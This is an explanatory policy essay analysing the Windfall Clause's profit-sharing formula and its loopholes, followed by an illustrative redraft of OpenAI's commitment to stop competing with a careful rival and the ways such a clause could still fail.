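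O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a company that makes a $5 trillion profit in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It would owe nothing on the first $268 billion, about $24 billion on profit between $268 billion and $2.68 trillion, and $464 billion on the rest, for a total of $488 billion.

If world output is roughly $120 trillion, a company starts to owe money once it earns more than $120 billion a year. Some illustrative profits would produce these results:

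| Annual profit | Amount owed | Share of profit owed |
|---|---|---|
| $260 billion | $1.4 billion | 0.5% |
| $1.2 trillion | $10.8 billion | 0.9% |
| $3 trillion | $371 billion | 12% |
| $20 trillion | $6.2 trillion | 31% |

The payment would barely affect a company in the first row. Who signs also matters, because if most of the profit from AI goes to the developers' suppliers, including chip companies such as Nvidia, a pledge by the developers alone won't cover it.

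#### Objections

Many people would prefer to tax such profits and let elected governments spend the money. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better overall, but they reply that a company can sign a pledge without waiting for a political majority, and that the money can cross borders, whereas most taxes stay in the country that collects them. The clause could also excuse a company if the combined burden of taxes and the pledge became unreasonable. *Democratising AI* (2023) presents the pledge as a middle way, given the concern that taxes may be insufficient if a few laboratories capture the profits.

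Profit is also easy to move. If the company earning $3 trillion split into three equal companies, each would stay in the second bracket and owe $8.8 billion, so the total would fall from $371 billion to $26 billion. To prevent this, the clause would have to count the profits of affiliates, successors and anyone who licenses the technology on unusually generous terms. Even then, a company could reduce its profit by spending more on salaries or expansion. O'Keefe and colleagues expect careful drafting to partly solve this problem but concede that the clause probably cannot stop a company that deliberately breaks it.

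It is also unclear who would enforce the windfall pledge. OpenAI's profit cap was a similar formula, and the company removed the cap before it had produced a large payment for the nonprofit. Such a pledge needs a named recipient with a contractual right to the money and no power to give that right away, as in Nationwide's agreement with its foundation.

The last difficulty is getting companies to sign. O'Keefe and colleagues assume a 1 percent chance of the $5 trillion profit and estimate the expected cost of signing at about $650 million in 2010 dollars, using a discount rate of roughly 10 percent. At exactly 10 percent, the estimate would be closer to $1 billion. They compare their figure with the $414 million that the most generous corporate donor gave in 2015. They also argue that American law judges such a commitment by its expected cost when the company makes it, as it does with stock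 options that later become very valuable.

The argument works only while success is unlikely. On their figures, the expected cost rises to $6.5 billion when the chance of success reaches 10 percent and to $32 billion at 50 percent. A company is most willing to sign when it probably won't have to pay, and by the time the public cares about the pledge, the company has a strong reason to escape it.

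### Redrafting OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI's leaders judge whether its promise to stop competing with a careful rival has taken effect. Altman gave a good reason to want someone else to decide when he wrote in April 2026 that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", as quoted by Euronews.

The redraft below is only an illustration. OpenAI has not proposed or adopted it, and the numbers are starting points for negotiation.

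1. Defined terms. An "advanced system" is an AI system, built by any method, that can do at least half of the tasks on the Panel's list as well as a competent worker and at no greater cost. The Panel draws the list at random from all paid work and replaces it every year. A "qualifying project" is a developer outside the Company's group that has passed an independent safety audit in the past year and agreed in writing to accept help.
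2. Trigger. The Panel finds that a qualifying project has a better-than-even chance of building an advanced system within two years and is likelier than the Company to build one first.
3. Decider. The Panel has five members with no financial interest in any AI developer. The Company appoints one, and a national academy of sciences appoints four. Each serves a single six-year term.
4. Deadline. The Panel publishes a decision with reasons every six months, and within 60 days of a request from an enforcer. The Company answers the Panel's questions within 14 days. If it fails to, the Panel presumes that the missing information supports the trigger.
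5. Consequence. Within 30 days of the finding, the Company stops all work meant to produce a system that does better on the Panel's list than its best existing one. It offers the project its safety research and a fifth of its computing capacity. These duties last until the Panel withdraws the finding.
6. Amendment. Any change, including a change to this term, needs the consent of the board and four Panel members in two votes at least a year apart. No change affects an earlier finding or a pending request.
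7. Enforcer. A named charity, using money the Company sets aside in advance, and the attorney general of California may each sue for an order to comply and for $100 million per day of breach, payable to the charity. Neither may accept payment for dropping a claim. The Company may not transfer its models to anyone who has not accepted this clause.

#### A new technical approach

If the leading system in 2035 is thousands of small models working together instead of one large model, the definition still applies, because it counts tasks and does not mention how the system works. The duty to stop also applies if the Company improves its results by running more copies of an existing model, which a ban on "training" would not have covered.

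The threshold could still be reached too late. A system that does only a fifth of paid work might be able to conduct AI research by itself and improve very quickly. The drafters could add a separate test for AI research, but the next dangerous ability may be one they have not thought of.

#### A merger

If the Company buys the qualifying project, the project becomes part of the Company's group and no longer triggers the clause. The clause should therefore require the Panel's consent to such a purchase. A ban would go too far, because a merger between two careful developers could be the best way to end a race.

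A purchase of the Company itself is harder to deal with. The Company would remain bound, but the buyer could hire the Company's researchers into another laboratory and continue the work there with the buyer's own models. The clause can restrict the sale of models but cannot make researchers stay. OpenAI's board also had no way to make employees stay when it dismissed Altman.

#### A hostile interpreter

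Suppose the academy appoints four members who think the Company must win the race for the sake of national security, and they put the rival's chance at 49 percent. A court can check whether they met the deadline, saw the evidence and gave reasons, but it cannot prove that the right number was 51. Members who favored the rival could just as easily choose 51 and halt the Company.

A measured trigger would leave less room for this. For example, the clause could apply once a rival's system does 30 percent of the tasks on the list. But that would leave less time to act, and the rival would have to submit its best system for testing.

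#### Where the clause still fails

The rival may refuse help, in which case no project qualifies. A written agreement to accept help would also worsen the antitrust problem, because it would be a contract between two competitors under which one of them stops. The competitors would need to settle that with the authorities well before the trigger.

The payments may also be too small. At $100 million a day, two years of breach would cost the Company $73 billion, far less than it would gain if being first is worth $1 trillion. A court order would matter more, but a government that wanted the Company to continue might pass a law overriding it.

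The redraft also shares a flaw with the original. If a third developer is careless and nearly as advanced, the Company's withdrawal leaves that developer in the race with one fewer careful competitor. An exception for that case would let the Company keep going almost whenever it wanted, because some developer will nearly always look careless to its rivals.
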